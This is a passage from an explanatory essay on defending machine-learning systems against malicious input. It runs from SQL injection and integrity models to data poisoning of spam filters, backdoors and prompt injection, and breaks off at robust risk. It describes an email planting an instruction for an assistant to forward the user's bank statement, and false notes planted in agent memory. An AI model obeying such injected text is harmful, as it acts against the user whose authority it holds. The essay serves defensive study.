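# Securing machine-learning systems against malicious inputs from many sources

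## How ordinary software is secured against malicious input

Computer security aims to make a system behave as its owners require even when someone tries to make it misbehave. Most attacks arrive as input. An attacker who cannot touch a company's machines can still fill in its web form, send it mail or hand it a file, and a flawed program may respond to carefully built input by doing something its author never intended. Machine-learning systems get their behaviour from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, and they take input from an unusually large number of parties: strangers whose web pages supply training text, firms that supply ready-made models and code, and the people and documents that the system meets in use. The terms for discussing whether such a system can withstand these parties come from decades of work on ordinary software, which in a few cases is known to withstand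 malicious input.

A claim that a system is secure has no content until someone specifies what the system must do and whom it must withstand. A security policy states what the system must always or never do. A bank might adopt the policy that no customer ever sees another customer's balance, and to a security engineer its software is correct if that policy holds. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, complained that the literature of their day offered many "security models" without explaining what a security model was. They separated the policy from the model, which only describes what the machine does, and set out four steps: finding out what a given community needs, expressing it as a formal requirement, modeling the system the community uses, and proving that the model meets the requirement. Only the proof is purely mathematical, and it cannot make up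 for anything the bank left out of its policy.

A threat model is the set of assumptions about the attacker under which an engineer makes a security claim. It covers the attacker's goal (reading other people's balances, say), knowledge (perhaps the site's full source code) and capability (sending any text to the web form, any number of times, but not logging in to the database server). The trust boundary is where data from a party the builder does not control enters the system. On the bank's site, this is where the program reads the text a visitor typed. An untrusted source is any source of input that an attacker could write to, even if no one has attacked through it, so the bank's honest customers count as untrusted too.

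With those terms fixed, a security guarantee is an argument for a sentence of this form:

> For every attacker strategy the threat model allows, the policy holds.

Reliability is a different kind of claim:

> For inputs drawn from the usual distribution, failure has probability at most δ.

A low failure rate on ordinary inputs does not make software secure against an attacker. Suppose testers feed a form ten million ordinary names and it mishandles ten of them. A failure rate of one in a million is excellent for most purposes, but an attacker who discovers one of those ten names can submit it repeatedly and make the form fail every time. Security guarantees can still involve probability if the randomness comes from something the attacker doesn't choose. For example, a cryptographer may prove that any attacker with realistic computing power has only a tiny probability of forging a message,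 where the probability comes from the defender's secret random key. The form's failure rate instead depends on which names are submitted, and the attacker chooses those. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) similarly defines a system's security largely by which computations can and cannot occur in it under all possible inputs.

### A web form and a database query

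SQL is the language in which most programs put questions to a database. Imagine that the bank's site asks for a user name and looks up the matching balance. A programmer in a hurry builds the question by pasting the visitor's text, here called `custname`, between two pieces of SQL:

```
"SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = '" + custname + "'"
```

A visitor who types `alice` produces a query that ends in `user_name = 'alice'`, and all is well. Now a visitor types `' OR '1'='1`. After the pasting, the database receives this:

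```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The visitor's first quotation mark closes the string that the programmer opened, so the database parses everything after it as SQL. The condition becomes "the name is empty, or 1 equals 1", which is true of every row, and the database returns every balance in the table. This attack is called SQL injection. Other inputs can append whole commands, which the database runs with the site's privileges. An honest customer named O'Brien would also break the query, but would cause only an error message. Many programmers first encounter the flaw this way, as a small reliability problem.

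The database itself has not malfunctioned. According to Sassaman and colleagues, the attacker's query is valid for the database in isolation and invalid only for the database's role in the larger application. They trace all injection attacks to a weak boundary between the control channel, which carries commands, and the data channel, which carries the data the commands act on.

One defense is to clean the text first, by removing quotation marks or "escaping" them, which marks them as ordinary characters. This often works, but it is only safe if the cleaning code interprets every possible string the same way the database does. Sassaman and colleagues cite a 2006 PostgreSQL vulnerability in which a checker that assumed one byte per character would accept a string that the server, reading several bytes per character, interpreted as ending early. The server then treated the rest of the string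 as code.

The better repair changes the channel. Programmers call it a parameterised query, and in the example from GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) the SQL looks like this:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?
```

The programmer sends the database a complete query with a parameter, written as a question mark, where the value belongs. The database parses the query and settles its structure. The program then sends the visitor's text separately as the parameter's value, after parsing is finished. If the text is `' OR '1'='1`, the database searches for a customer with that name and finds none. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit body that publishes security guidance for programmers, explains that all the SQL stays within the application and the database can distinguish code from data whatever the visitor supplies.

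Keeping the query separate from the visitor's text provides a full guarantee. The policy is that the text never alters the structure of the query, and the threat model allows the visitor to submit any string. The argument doesn't depend on any particular attack string, so it also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. It assumes that the database and the library connecting the program to it both implement the separation correctly. Some libraries only imitate parameters by escaping the text and inserting it into the query.

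Parameterization also protects against less than a newcomer might expect. The repaired query still breaks the bank's original policy, because any visitor who types `alice` gets Alice's balance and the code doesn't check that the visitor is Alice. A safe query can also store false data, such as an income the user never earned. Text that was harmless in one table can still do damage if another program pastes it into a second query. And GitHub points out that some parts of a SQL query cannot be parameters, so the programmer has to go back to checking those by hand.

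Software can also stay vulnerable long after a fix is known. In March 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint alert after attackers used SQL injection against a file-transfer product, affecting thousands of organisations (CISA, 2024). CISA noted that programmers had known the flaw and its remedy for two decades, yet manufacturers were still shipping products with the flaw. According to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, FBI release secure by design alert*, the agencies called input cleaning brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often possible to bypass. They urged manufacturers to enforce parameterised queries across whole applications.

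### Authority, origin and influence

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protecting stored information, two of which matter here. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object against the record of who may do what, however the request arrives. Least privilege means that every program and user has only the authority the job requires. Suppose a bank's lookup page connects to the database through an account that can only read one table. A successful injection attack could then leak that table but not change or delete anything. Least privilege limits the damage a flaw can do, even if nobody has found the flaw, but does not remove it.

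Checking every request is not enough when the program making the request acts for two parties at once. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example, a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the engineers gave it a licence to write to any file in SYSX. Users could also ask the compiler to put debugging output in a file of their choosing. Somebody learned that the company's billing records were in (SYSX)BILL and named that file for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's request and allowed it because the compiler held a licence for SYSX, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

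Every check in that story passed, because the compiler was allowed to write to the billing file even though the user was not. The compiler had no way to specify to the operating system whose authority it was using. Hardy calls it a deputy serving two masters, and he argues that the obvious fixes fail. The compiler cannot refuse every file in SYSX, since some user may have legitimate access to a file there, and it cannot keep a list of sensitive files, since the list changes. Tymshare added a system call that let a program state which of its two authorities it was using, but then found that some applications needed more than two. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

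Hardy's answer was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to a particular object. The user hands the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name. The ticket both identifies the file and carries permission to write to it, so the user cannot identify a file to the compiler without also supplying that permission. Someone with no right to the billing file has no ticket for it. A web application that pastes visitors' text into queries is in much the same position as the compiler, because it has wide authority over the database and lets strangers supply the words that direct that authority. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later gave the first formal definition of when a program is free of such attacks, and related it to the integrity of information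 flow, which Biba had studied a decade before Hardy.

Biba (1977) wrote *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* for the US Air Force, where computer security had until then meant secrecy. He pointed out that some data can be public but must still be protected from changes. For example, anyone may read a database of interstate roads, but almost no one should be able to change it, because logistics programs depend on it in an emergency. He defined integrity as the assurance that a subsystem will keep behaving as its creator intended, provided it behaved properly to begin with. He also distinguished direct sabotage, like a knife attack, from indirect sabotage, like poisoned food. Nearly all malicious input is indirect sabotage, in which the victim completes the attack by consuming something an enemy prepared.

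His strict integrity policy assigns a level *il* to every program (a "subject", *s*) and every store of data (an "object", *o*), with higher levels for things that matter more and that more trustworthy people control. It then imposes these rules:

- *s* may read *o* only if il(*s*) ≤ il(*o*);
- *s* may modify *o* only if il(*o*) ≤ il(*s*);
- *s*₁ may call on *s*₂ only if il(*s*₂) ≤ il(*s*₁).

So a program reads nothing less trustworthy than itself and writes to nothing more trustworthy than itself. From this Biba proves that information can never reach an object with a higher integrity level (il) than the object it came from. Suppose information travels from object *o*₁ through a chain of programs to object *o*ₙ₊₁. At each link some program *s*ᵢ reads *o*ᵢ and writes *o*ᵢ₊₁, so il(*o*ᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(*s*ᵢ) ≤ il(*o*ᵢ). Together these inequalities give il(*o*ₙ₊₁) ≤ il(*o*₁). This holds for a chain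 of any length, but it keeps untrustworthy data out of trusted stores only if the levels were assigned correctly.

Biba acknowledged that the strict policy is very restrictive. A bank's web program has to read what strangers type and update accounts, but the policy forbids any single program from doing both. One alternative, the low-water mark policy, lets a program read anything but lowers its level to that of the least trusted data it has read. A program can then lock itself out of files it needs and have to be restarted to regain access. Biba's ring policy permits all reading and restricts only writing, so each program must check what it reads. Ordinary web software follows something like the ring policy, so its security depends heavily on how well it checks its input.

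Biba's rules constrain who may touch what. Goguen and Meseguer went after the thing that those rules are for, which is influence. They treat a system as an abstract machine. Users issue commands, each command may change the machine's state, and each user sees some output that depends on the state. Let *w* be any sequence of commands by any users, and let *w*ᵤ be what user *u* sees after it. Let P_G(*w*) be the same sequence with every command by members of a group G deleted. Then G does not interfere with a group G′ if, for every *w* and every *u* in G′,

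*w*ᵤ = P_G(*w*)ᵤ.

This means the second group sees exactly what it would have seen if the first group had never used the machine. In the paper's example, a file F does not exist at the start. If the commands to create, write, modify and delete F do not interfere with *u*, the system will always report to *u* that F does not exist, whatever anyone else has done to it. The "for every *w*" corresponds to "for every attacker strategy" in the guarantee, with the possible strategies now defined exactly.

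The definition of noninterference compares two runs, one real and one with commands deleted, so nobody can detect a violation by watching a single run for a forbidden act. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, a survey of the field, warns that security properties are subtler than a ban on certain behaviours and tend not to survive the usual methods of refining a design step by step. Goguen and Meseguer also note that their approach does not cover user authentication, fault tolerance, or the inference of secrets from facts someone is allowed to see. Plain noninterference is also too strict for most useful services. A bank's customers, for example, are supposed to affect its ledger, though only through the code that checks their requests, so deleting their commands changes the ledger. A 1992 report from SRI International dealt with policies that allow influence only through an approved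 intermediary. Reid, in *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies*, takes it to be the accepted extension.

### Recognising input before acting on it

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is a research programme that specifies what the approved intermediary should do. It treats the set of acceptable inputs as a formal language with a written grammar. A dedicated piece of code, the recogniser, must establish that the whole of an input belongs to that language before any other part of the program acts on it. LANGSEC's *The Tower of Babel*, the project's own statement, attributes much of the internet's insecurity to the usual practice of scattering input checks through the code, where they never fully guarantee what later code assumes.

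The underlying theory classifies input formats by how powerful a machine must be to recognize them. Simple patterns, such as a date, need only a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Nested structures, such as brackets within brackets to any depth, need a machine with a stack to keep count. For some more complex formats, no algorithm can decide whether every possible input is valid. Sassaman and colleagues argue that no amount of checking code or testing will secure programs that read such a format, and that the remedy is to design a simpler one. They treat computing power as a privilege that designers should grant as sparingly as any other.

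Several tools against SQL injection used too weak a recogniser, approximating the set of legitimate queries with a finite-state machine. One research team defended this approach by arguing that the nested constructions it could not handle did not occur in practice. Sassaman and colleagues found four such constructions in the grammar of the PostgreSQL database. Their own tool, Dejector, starts from a list of queries known to be good, reduces the database's grammar to the rules those queries use, and rejects any query that does not fit the reduced grammar. However, it works with only one exact revision of the database's parser.

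That drawback leads to a second requirement, that two programs handling the same message must read it the same way. Programs that handled website certificates once failed to do this. An attacker asked a certificate authority to sign the name `www.paypal.com\x00.badguy.com`, where `\x00` stands for a zero byte. The authority read the entire string, saw a name under badguy.com, which the attacker owned, and signed. Some browsers stopped reading at the zero byte and accepted the certificate as proof that they had reached PayPal. Each program's reading was consistent on its own, but the difference between them made the attack possible. It is possible to prove that two parsers agree if the language they read is simple enough, but the general problem is undecidable for more complex languages.

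The theorems here are solid, but the larger claim, that complicated input languages explain most insecurity, is a hypothesis that its proponents support with well-chosen cases. Even when the general problem is undecidable, an engineer may still be able to verify a particular program. A recogniser checks only whether an input has the right form, so it would accept a grammatical order such as "Pay 500 pounds to account 1234" even if the order were fraudulent. The method also requires someone to write down the grammar, which is feasible for a payment order but has no obvious counterpart for a photograph or an email in English.

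### The vocabulary of machine learning

Photographs and emails are what machine-learning systems handle. A model, in this field, is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers inside it, called parameters or weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions or more. Nobody sets these numbers by hand. Training is the automatic process that sets them: a program runs the model on examples, measures how far each output is from the wanted one, and nudges every parameter in the direction that shrinks the error, over and over. In symbols, training looks for parameters θ that make the average error

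(1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

small over n training examples, where f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's output on example i, yᵢ is the wanted output and ℓ measures the discrepancy. What comes out is a file of numbers. Engineers can run it and test it, but it contains no line of code that they could read as the rule for a particular decision.

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process to build up a reply. Developers usually train the model in stages. Pretraining, the longest stage, teaches it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning continues the training on smaller, more carefully chosen sets of material, such as sample conversations or ratings of the model's answers, so that the model follows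 instructions or suits a particular trade. Inference is the use of the finished model, when its parameters normally stay fixed and only the input changes. That input typically holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents the task needs, all in one sequence of tokens, with no counterpart to the question mark in the bank's repaired query.

An agent is a language model connected to tools. The model can output a request in an agreed format, such as to search the web, send a message or run code. An ordinary program then carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. A web page that the agent fetches in one step therefore helps determine the agent's next action, which it takes with whatever authority the user gave it.

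## Where a learned system's inputs come from and who can write to them

A bank's programmers can finish the code behind a form before any stranger types into it, so they can draw a trust boundary around the program and control what crosses it. A learned system already contains strangers' material when it goes into service. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) point out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that computer security traditionally sets clear boundaries between a system and the outside world, while the most critical ingredient of a machine-learning system, its training data, comes directly from that outside world. If a company trains on its users' data, an attacker can get malicious examples into the training set just by opening an account. Researchers call it data poisoning when someone adds or changes training data to change what the trained model does.

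Steinhardt and his co-authors describe their threat model as a game that starts with *n* honest examples. The attacker, who knows these examples and the training algorithm, adds ε*n* more, where ε represents the attacker's resources. The defender then trains on the mixture. With 100,000 honest reviews and ε = 0.03, the attacker adds 3,000 reviews. The attacker cannot alter other people's reviews without breaking into the database, but anyone can submit product reviews, social-media feedback or insurance claims. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* gives the example of malware detectors. Their developers often collect training samples from web repositories and from honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract attacks, so the people who write malware supply the data.

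Under Biba's strict integrity policy, a model trained on web pages cannot have a higher integrity level than the least trustworthy page in its training set. A developer who uses the model for anything that requires a higher level is no longer following the policy, and needs another argument that this use is safe.

### Why builders accept so many sources

Large general-purpose models work best when trained on very large datasets, so developers commonly scrape text from a wide range of public sources, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Nobody reads most of this text before it is used, largely because there is too much of it. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 23,000 years to read a training set of a trillion words.

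Some systems also need data that is only days old. Experts used to write the rules for network intrusion detectors by hand. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) note in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that these rules often missed new kinds of intrusion, so researchers turned to learning. A detector that keeps learning can adapt to changes in the traffic, but this gives an adversary a chance to steer how it changes. A gradual attack may be hard to notice because the detector's behavior is supposed to change. The builder can limit the attacker's influence by fixing more of that behavior in advance, but this also limits the influence of honest data.

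Other information can come only from users. A developer who wants to know which answers people found useless, or which messages they consider junk, has to ask them, and some of the people who reply may be attackers. Developers also reuse each other's work, because few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch. According to Vassilev and colleagues, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application. A hospital that adapts a downloaded model therefore depends on all the sources the model's maker used, usually without having a list of them.

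Finally, many products are useful only because they read things that strangers wrote. An assistant that refused all outside content would be much easier to secure, but it couldn't summarise a user's email.

### Who can write to each source

The sources differ in who can write to them, when the material starts to affect the system and how long the effect lasts. The last column gives the check an attacker would usually face.

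| Source | Who can write to it | When it takes effect | How long the effect lasts | Usual check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawled web text | Anyone who can publish a page or post on someone else's | At pretraining | Until the developer trains a new model without it | Automatic filters for quality and duplicates |
| Curated sites, such as an encyclopedia | Contributors, and anyone who takes over a contributor's account | At training, or at use if the system looks things up there | Until retraining, or until an editor corrects the page if the system only looks it up | The site's moderators and edit history |
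| Paid annotators | The annotators, and anyone working through their accounts | At fine-tuning | Until retraining | Several people labelling the same item; test questions with known answers |
| User feedback | Anyone with an account | At the next round of training | Until other data outweighs it or the developer removes it and retrains | Limits per account; abuse detection |
| Model-written data | Indirectly, anyone who influenced the model that wrote it | When another model trains on it | Possibly through several generations of models | Automatic scoring, often by another model |
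| Downloaded weights and libraries | The publisher, and anyone who takes over the publisher's account | When a program loads or runs them | Until the builder replaces them | Signatures, checksums and malware scans |
| User prompts | The user, and anyone whose text the user pastes in | At once | Usually the rest of the conversation | The model's training to refuse some requests; input filters |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can add or edit a file in the searched collection | When a search returns the file | One conversation, then again whenever a search returns it | Access permissions on the collection |
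| Tool outputs | Whoever runs the tool or wrote what it returns, such as the sender of an email | When the agent reads them | The rest of the task, plus the lasting results of any action | Filters; asking the user to confirm some actions |
| Stored memory | The user, and possibly the author of anything the model read before saving a note | In later sessions | Until someone deletes the entry | A page where the user can inspect entries |
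| Sensors | Anyone who can put an object, sound or light within range | At the moment of capture | As long as the object stays in range | Comparison with a second sensor |

In practice, an attacker can sometimes reach fewer inputs than the second column suggests. Anyone can publish a web page, but the crawler may never visit it, so researchers have had to measure how much web training data an outsider can reach. Attackers can more clearly reach systems through downloads, because they have already published malicious packages and model files.

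Material that enters through training takes effect slowly and is difficult to remove. Deleting a web page does not change a model that has already trained on it. A malicious document that a model reads during use takes effect immediately, and its influence normally ends with the conversation, but ending the conversation does not reverse actions the model has already taken, such as sending a payment. Material in stored memory also takes effect without any training, but it can last for months.

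Most of the checks catch typical junk, but none is a recogniser in the LangSec sense. A duplicate filter removes repeated copies of an advertisement but passes a well-written falsehood that appears once. A signature shows who published a file, which helps if the publisher is honest and nobody has stolen the signing key.

Material also moves between rows. An assistant might quote a web page in an answer, the user might give the answer a thumbs-up, and the provider might use that conversation in the next round of training. The provider's records would then list the user as the source of text that a stranger wrote.

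### A spam filter that learns from its users' mail

SpamBayes is a free email filter that learns from messages labelled as spam or as legitimate mail, which its developers call "ham". For each word it compares two numbers, the fraction *a* of spam messages that contain the word and the fraction *b* of ham messages that do. The word's raw spam score is

P = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

SpamBayes pulls the scores of rarely seen words toward a preset value, then combines the most significant scores in a message into one number between 0 and 1. By default, it marks the message as ham if that number is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

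Anyone who knows an address can write to this filter, which classifies each message on arrival. If an organisation then retrains the filter every week on everyone's mail, the message also changes the word scores used for all its staff. In the table's terms, the message is like a user prompt when it arrives and becomes user feedback when the filter is retrained.

Early experiments mostly tested whether a message could get past a filter when it arrived. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two attacks that John Graham-Cumming presented in 2004 against another filter, POPFile. When he added random words to a small spam message, the filter delivered only 0.04% of the altered copies. He had more success when he learned which copies had got through by using a web bug, a hidden remote image that alerts the sender when someone receives the message. But this took 10,000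 messages to a single user, far too many for a spammer with a list of millions.

The spam filter SpamBayes seemed vulnerable to added common words. In *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, a post to the SpamBayes developers' mailing list, Meyer (2004) reported rerunning another team's test by adding common words to one spam message. With 100 added words, the filter marked 781 of 1,000 versions as ham (legitimate mail) and none as spam. However, the original message had scored only about 0.93, barely above the spam threshold, so the result is little evidence of how the attack would work on spam that scored well above it.

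In *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) attacked a spam filter through its training data. They used a public collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams. To every spam, in both the training and test sets, they added two words in the subject line and a hundred in the body, drawn at random from the thousand most common English words. They then trained a naive Bayes classifier, a simple filter that works from word frequencies. It still caught all the spam, but its precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really were spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1%. The filter therefore rejected roughly 235 legitimate messages, up from about 87. For a version of the classifier that ignored uninformative words, precision fell from 94.5% to 84.5%.

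In the formula, adding common words to spam raises *a* for those words and leaves *b* unchanged, so their scores go up and every later message that contains them looks more like spam. This harms the user, but it also makes the spammer's own mail less likely to get through. Stern and his co-authors saw that the attack would need all the biggest spammers to cooperate, and that anyone who left the common words out would get more mail delivered than their competitors. They also expected filters with a long history of clean mail to change very slowly, so they concluded that the attack was no immediate danger.

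That argument assumes that the attacker wants mail delivered. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) considers an attacker who wants mail blocked, such as a contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing competing bids. This attacker needs no one's cooperation. The paper lets the attacker write the body of a message but not its headers, and it assumes that the victim always labels the attack messages as spam. The second restriction does not hinder the attacker, because the messages are spam and a careful user who labels them correctly does exactly what the attacker needs. This is a good example of what Biba called indirect sabotage. The NIST catalogue dates the first poisoning attack on spam classification to this 2008 work, although Stern's experiment is four years older.

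In the dictionary attack, each message contains an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spams and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "scaffolding" appears in 2 of the spams and 20 of the legitimate messages. Its spam score is 0.09. After the filter trains on 101 attack messages as spam, the share of spams containing the word rises from 2/5,000 to 103/5,101, and its score rises to 0.83. The score of a more common word, found in 50 spams and 500 legitimate messages, rises only from 0.09 to 0.23. The attack therefore most affects rarer words, including the names and technical terms that distinguish a person's mail.

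*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) reports how attack messages affected a spam filter when they made up 1% of the training set, using inboxes of about 1,000 messages. Without an attack, the filter recognised 97% of legitimate mail. Attack messages containing the words in an English dictionary reduced this to 66%. A list of 90,000 words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, reduced it to 47%, because the list included slang and misspellings that appear in people's mail but not in dictionaries. An idealised attack using every possible word reduced it to 4.6%.

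The 1% figure is a little misleading because it counts messages rather than words. At 2% of messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the honest mail. A limit on message length would have stopped this version, though Nelson and colleagues expected that attackers could adapt to such checks.

The contractor can also target the rival bids by sending spam filled with words likely to appear in them, such as the competitors' names and products. When the attacker guessed half the words in a target message and again controlled 1% of the training set, the filter classified only 5.8% of the targets as ham.

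The Berkeley team tried a defense called Reject On Negative Impact. For each new training message, the defender trains one filter with it and one without it, tests both on a set of mail with known labels, and discards the message if it makes accuracy noticeably worse. This caught every dictionary message but did poorly against the focused attack. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target, which made the attack messages easiest to detect, the defense removed only a quarter of them, and the filter still marked 66% of the targets as spam. The defender measures average accuracy over a sample of ordinary mail, and blocking one particular future message barely changes that average. Training also took about a hundred times as long, although the team had not optimised its code.

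### Attacks on training and attacks on use

The Berkeley team had been sorting such attacks since 2006 along three axes, with two options on each, giving eight classes. The first axis is influence. A causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits mistakes the model already makes. The second is the kind of security violation. In an integrity attack, the system accepts something harmful, as when spam reaches the inbox. In an availability attack, the system makes so many errors, usually by rejecting legitimate input, that it stops being useful. This meaning of integrity is narrower than Biba's, which covered any departure from what the creator intended. The third axis is specificity, which ranges from targeted attacks on one message or person to indiscriminate attacks where almost any error will do.

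Graham-Cumming's extra words were an exploratory attack on integrity. The dictionary attack is causative, indiscriminate and aimed at availability, and the attack on rival bids is the same except that it is targeted. Barreno and colleagues illustrate a causative attack on integrity with a hypothetical spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends harmless mail like "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that counts single words can't tell the two messages apart, so if it learns that the harmless mail is legitimate, it will let the advertisement through.

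The influence axis matters most for deciding what a security claim has to cover, because it determines whether the attacker or the defender moves first. In an exploratory attack, the defender has already trained the model, and the attacker searches for inputs it gets wrong. In a causative attack, the attacker moves before training, so the defender has to choose a training method that works whatever the attacker has added to the training data. A defender may do well against one kind of attack and badly against the other. Both papers assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm, following the usual principle that it is safer to overestimate an attacker than to underestimate one.

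The taxonomy grew out of work on filters and intrusion detectors, which only classify inputs as harmful or harmless, so the worst error they can make is to misclassify an input.

### An assistant that reads mail and browses

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to find the restaurant Dana recommended and book a table for Friday. The agent has access to the user's mailbox, a web browser and a calendar.

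Many people have influenced a model's output before the user types anything. The model has trained on crawled web pages, on answers that paid annotators wrote or ranked, and perhaps on users' ratings and text from earlier models. The application around it runs on libraries that other people maintain. When the user sends a request, the application adds the developer's instructions and any notes saved from earlier sessions.

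The assistant then searches the mailbox for "Dana" and "restaurant". The results include Dana's message and any other message containing those words, which anyone can send. Next it opens the restaurant's website, where the text may come from the owner, the web designer, advertisers and reviewers. The assistant fills in the booking form and adds the dinner to the calendar. It may also save a note that the user likes this restaurant.

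Any of those strangers could have written an instruction instead of information. A message that mentions Dana and restaurants might also contain an instruction to forward the user's latest bank statement to some address. If the assistant follows it, the attack is a prompt injection, in which a language model treats text in the content it processes as an instruction from its user or developer. Vassilev and colleagues trace many such weaknesses to the model receiving data and instructions through the same channel, and compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection.

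The mail provider's spam filter screens incoming messages, but it learned to recognise junk mail, such as advertisements for watches, so it is unlikely to stop a short, polite message about restaurants. A check on one source may test for something quite different from what the next program needs.

Both systems take input from an untrusted source, since anyone with the address can write to them, but they have very different authority. A fooled spam filter misfiles a message, whereas the assistant can read the whole mailbox and send mail in the user's name. Like Hardy's compiler, the assistant uses one party's authority to act on another party's input.

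The saved note is harder to classify. An attacker who gets a false note into the assistant's memory, as researchers have done with agents, changes neither the training data nor the weights. The attack is therefore exploratory under the 2006 and 2010 definitions, but it still changes how the assistant behaves later, as a causative attack does.

### The official lists

The current edition of the NIST catalogue, NIST AI 100-2 E2025 (March 2025), separates predictive systems, such as spam filters, from generative ones, such as language models. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive systems, the attacker's goals are to disrupt availability, violate integrity and compromise privacy, for example by extracting training data. For generative systems, the catalogue adds misuse, where an attacker tries to get around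 the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs.

The list of capabilities closely matches the question of who can write to what. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters or the source code, or may be able to change a deployed model's inputs. Some attackers can only send queries and see the answers. A separate entry covers whether the attacker also controls the labels on poisoned examples, which Nelson's attacker did not. For generative systems, the catalogue includes control of resources that a model reads while in use, such as documents and web pages, and the stranger who emailed the assistant had this capability.

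Some attacks require access to more than one source. A backdoor is planted behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. An attacker who plants one through the training data must also be able to put the trigger into an input later. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoor attacks the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test inputs. A builder who looks at each source separately could miss that the same person can write to both.

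The catalogue is voluntary guidance and does not guarantee protection. It contrasts machine learning with modern cryptography, which often relies on algorithms with formal security proofs. The widely used learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and developers adopt many defenses because they seem to work in practice.

European Union law includes a similar list. The AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, including ones used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15*, an online copy that predates a July 2026 amendment to the Act, requires these systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the technical measures must address data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering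 with pre-trained components used in training), adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err), confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act treats accidents separately from attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that a model's outputs can change unexpectedly because of the model, its inputs or its training data, with or without an adversary. Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults, and requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk of biased outputs feeding back into later inputs. Paragraph 5 covers attacks but requires only "appropriate" measures, a much weaker standard than what security engineers call a guarantee.

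It is also unclear whether the wording covers every row of the table. Paragraph 5 doesn't mention prompt injection, although a court could well read "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" as covering it. Someone who opens an account and posts false reviews, as in Steinhardt's example, may not be an "unauthorised" third party, because the company authorised that person to post.

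These duties do not apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, it entered into force on 27 July and moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. An ordinary spam filter would probably never count as high-risk, but an assistant that sorts job applications for a company probably would.

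## Average accuracy and correctness on the worst input

A company that has built an assistant to sort job applications will want to test it before relying on it. Suppose the testers take 10,000 past applications that played no part in training, compare the model's decisions with those of experienced recruiters, and find 2% of them wrong. This result supports a real guarantee, on one condition: the test applications and the future ones must be independent random draws from the same distribution, D. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model's true error rate exceeds its error rate in a test of *n* cases by no more than

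√( ln(1/δ) / 2*n* ).

For *n* = 10,000 and δ = 0.001 the margin is about 0.019, so the testers can be 99.9% confident that the true rate is below 3.9%. Learning theory has looser bounds of the same kind for models that someone has judged only by their training data. All of them limit the expected loss, or risk,

R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ],

where D supplies the input x and its right answer y, and ℓ, as before, measures the error. This is average-case performance, meaning performance over typical inputs.

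An applicant who wants to get past the model can write fifty versions of her CV, try them on a copy of the model if she can get one, and submit the version that scores best. The guarantee then no longer applies, because she chose the input. Testing on a million applications would shrink the margin to a tenth of its size, but the company would learn nothing more about how the model handles the CV she chose, since the extra cases would also be drawn from D. The bound doesn't limit the model's behavior on inputs that never occur under D.

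CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a network that learned to tell cats from dogs in black-and-white photographs. It will probably work on colour photographs too, but it cannot recognise a fish if its training set contained no fish. Any builder could foresee that failure, but CSET points out that people cannot always guess which inputs will be unfamiliar to the model.

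### Robust risk

Robust risk adds the applicant to the definition:

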